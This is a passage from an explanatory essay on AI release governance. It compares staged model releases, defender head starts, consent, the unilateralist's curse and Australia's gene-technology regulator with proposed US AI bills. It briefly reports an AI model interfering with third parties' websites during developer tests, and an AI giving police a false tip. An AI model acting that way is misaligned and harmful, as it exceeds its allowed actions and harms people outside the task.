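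According to the note, withholding a model helps prevent catastrophic misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over the medium term, and is probably bad in the long run. Hackers and terrorists can't use a model they don't have, but neither can defenders, and society may be unprepared if a much stronger model arrives all at once. The tradeoff also depends on the type of attack. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but refusing dangerous biological requests hinders defenders less than refusing hacking requests does.

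It also considers a strategy of never releasing the most advanced model, so that defenders always have a better one than attackers. That might be the best protection against misuse, but it would be expensive and require discipline. The note suggests that the biggest drawback of public release may instead be that competitors can use or distill the model and so speed up AI development.

The incidents of 2026 support the note's attention to staff use but count against its claim that internal use causes no direct harm. The rest of its argument depends heavily on how soon models can automate AI research. If that is far off, a few months' delay to guard against hacking looks more attractive.

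The recommendation suggests a better use of the time. OpenAI's August 2026 pause stopped some of its training, so it did more than keep a finished model from the public. In Gans's model, nobody uses the technology while the planner waits, and delaying only the public release doesn't meet that condition.

### A head start for defenders

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modelled a compromise like Project Glasswing, in which a company gives a new model to defenders first. The company chooses how long the head start lasts, and defenders then race to patch software flaws before attackers exploit them. A defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch once it is released, and write code to exploit it.

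Each side attempts one step a week. A step that succeeds with probability κ (kappa) each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. The averages below are for a single flaw and use the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Claude Mythos Preview. They leave out the attacker's route through the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has a working exploit after |
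|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender has it, the defender finishes first on average.

In the full model, a head start was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations, depending on which AI model the company was releasing. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. A head start was also better than withholding the AI model from everyone.

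The weekly probabilities are estimates, however. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the probabilities from benchmark results. The simulations varied the probabilities according to how much the five experts disagreed. But one AI model played all five, so they may share errors that the 80 to 95 per cent range doesn't reflect.

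The 24-week figure is even less certain. It depends on the cost of delay, for which Landolt and colleagues had to choose a value because no public data exist, and they warn against treating the 24 weeks as a precise duration. They also leave out competing companies. If a competitor published comparable weights in the tenth week, attackers would no longer be a generation behind.

There is some direct evidence that a head start helps. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public had access to the model, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. The AI Futures Project objects in a note that releasing a model only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release. That is true for public understanding, but much less so for repairing widely used software. A short head start followed by public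 release would address both concerns reasonably well, as long as the company didn't use the model in the meantime to build a much stronger one.

### Consent and borders

In the economic models, one planner makes the decision, but in practice the people exposed to a release seldom have any say. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to the risk and can leave. The landowners in Malheur County who ended up with engineered bentgrass in their ditches never agreed to the risk, and neither did the Philadelphia police who received a false tip from an AI model.

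An experiment in a shared place is a political act as well as a scientific one, because it changes other people's surroundings. Those people therefore have a claim to a democratic procedure for deciding whether it goes ahead, even if the scientists are confident that it is safe. Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, since one person could block a release that everyone else wanted. Refusing a release also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them, such as children who lack vitamin A.

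Target Malaria came closer to getting consent than most developers do, because local communities in Burkina Faso had agreed to its mosquito release. The government still ended the project, so even careful local consultation may not settle who has the right to decide.

These decisions are harder when what is released can cross borders. Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that took effect in 2003, an exporter generally needs a country's consent before first shipping it a living GMO for release there. This works for shipped seed, but a mosquito with a gene drive can cross a border by itself. The United States, which grows the most GM crops, has not joined the treaty. No comparable international agreement covers published model weights.

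When any one of several parties can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic party tends to decide whether it happens. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers can each publish a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. With 20 developers it is about 88 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a party in this position should be more reluctant to act than its own judgement suggests, and should give weight to others having held back.

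The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any of five governments can block a safe and useful crop, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the crop will be blocked 41 per cent of the time. If a majority decides, the chance of wrongly blocking a safe crop, or of wrongly releasing a dangerous one, falls below 1 per cent. Real judgements aren't independent, because regulators read the same studies and developers use similar tests, so a majority would be wrong more often than this. Still, the example supports a shared decision over both unilateral release and unilateral veto, at least when a release affects everyone.

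### Australia's Gene Technology Regulator

Australia gives such decisions to a single independent regulator. The country's Gene Technology Act, in force since 2001, prohibits making, breeding, supplying or possessing a GMO unless the activity falls into a permitted class (Yusoff, 2025, *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*). Some low-risk work is exempt or needs only notification, but a release into the environment needs a licence. The law therefore applies long before a product reaches the public, while work is still in the laboratory, which is where the AI Futures Project thinks the danger from AI begins.

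Powles and Yusoff, in *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, want Australia to regulate AI as it regulates gene technology. The gene technology regulator's only task is to protect health and the environment. It has one committee of technical experts and another for ethics and community views, and it consults the public before any release into the environment. More than 200 accredited institutions have their own biosafety committees. By contrast, a 2024 government proposal for AI would have let developers decide whether a system was high-risk. Powles and Yusoff complain that it included no oversight, power of refusal or redress. Vermeer also thinks a governance model like the one for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks.

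Even an independent regulator would depend on AI developers for information, just as American crop inspectors depended on crop developers for genetic tests. So it would need its own technical staff and the power to examine unreleased models.

Powles and Yusoff argue that regulating a new technology until it has a history of harmless use saves innovation rather than stopping it. They don't compare Australia with countries that regulated less, and ITIF would say that Europe shows the opposite. A technology can build up that history only if somebody uses it, so their approach also relies on limited releases.

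A more serious problem is that the regulator never considers a technology's benefits. That protects its scientific judgement from commercial pressure, but it would also leave the regulator with no reason to hurry with a crop like Golden Rice. Somebody else would have to weigh the harm caused by delay, or the law would have to set deadlines.

Lawmakers also have to define what needs a licence. Australia's law applies because of the technique used to change an organism, whatever the result. Some AI laws also depend on how a developer made the model. The AI Futures Project's note describes two that set thresholds for the computing used in training, at 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. A rule based on the process covers products whose dangers nobody has yet identified, but a computing threshold can miss a small model distilled from a large one. For some gene-edited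 plants, the EU is moving to rules based on the changes in the plant instead of the technique.

### What the American bills would change

No American law yet gives this kind of regulator power over AI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model, but they don't need anyone's permission. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from the start of 2027.

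Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by December 4.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
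|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the way Europe approves crops, because a developer would need permission before release. But if approval took months and staff could use the model in the meantime, the Act would widen the gap that worries the AI Futures Project. The SAFE AI Act addresses that problem more directly, because evaluators inside a company could see a model before the public did.

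The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In its note, the AI Futures Project worries that liability would delay public release without affecting staff use. But a rule written this way could cover staff use too, because Claude interfered with third parties' websites during Anthropic's own tests.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the time horizon of the best models kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. An American licence also wouldn't bind a company such as Moonshot when it publishes weights in China.
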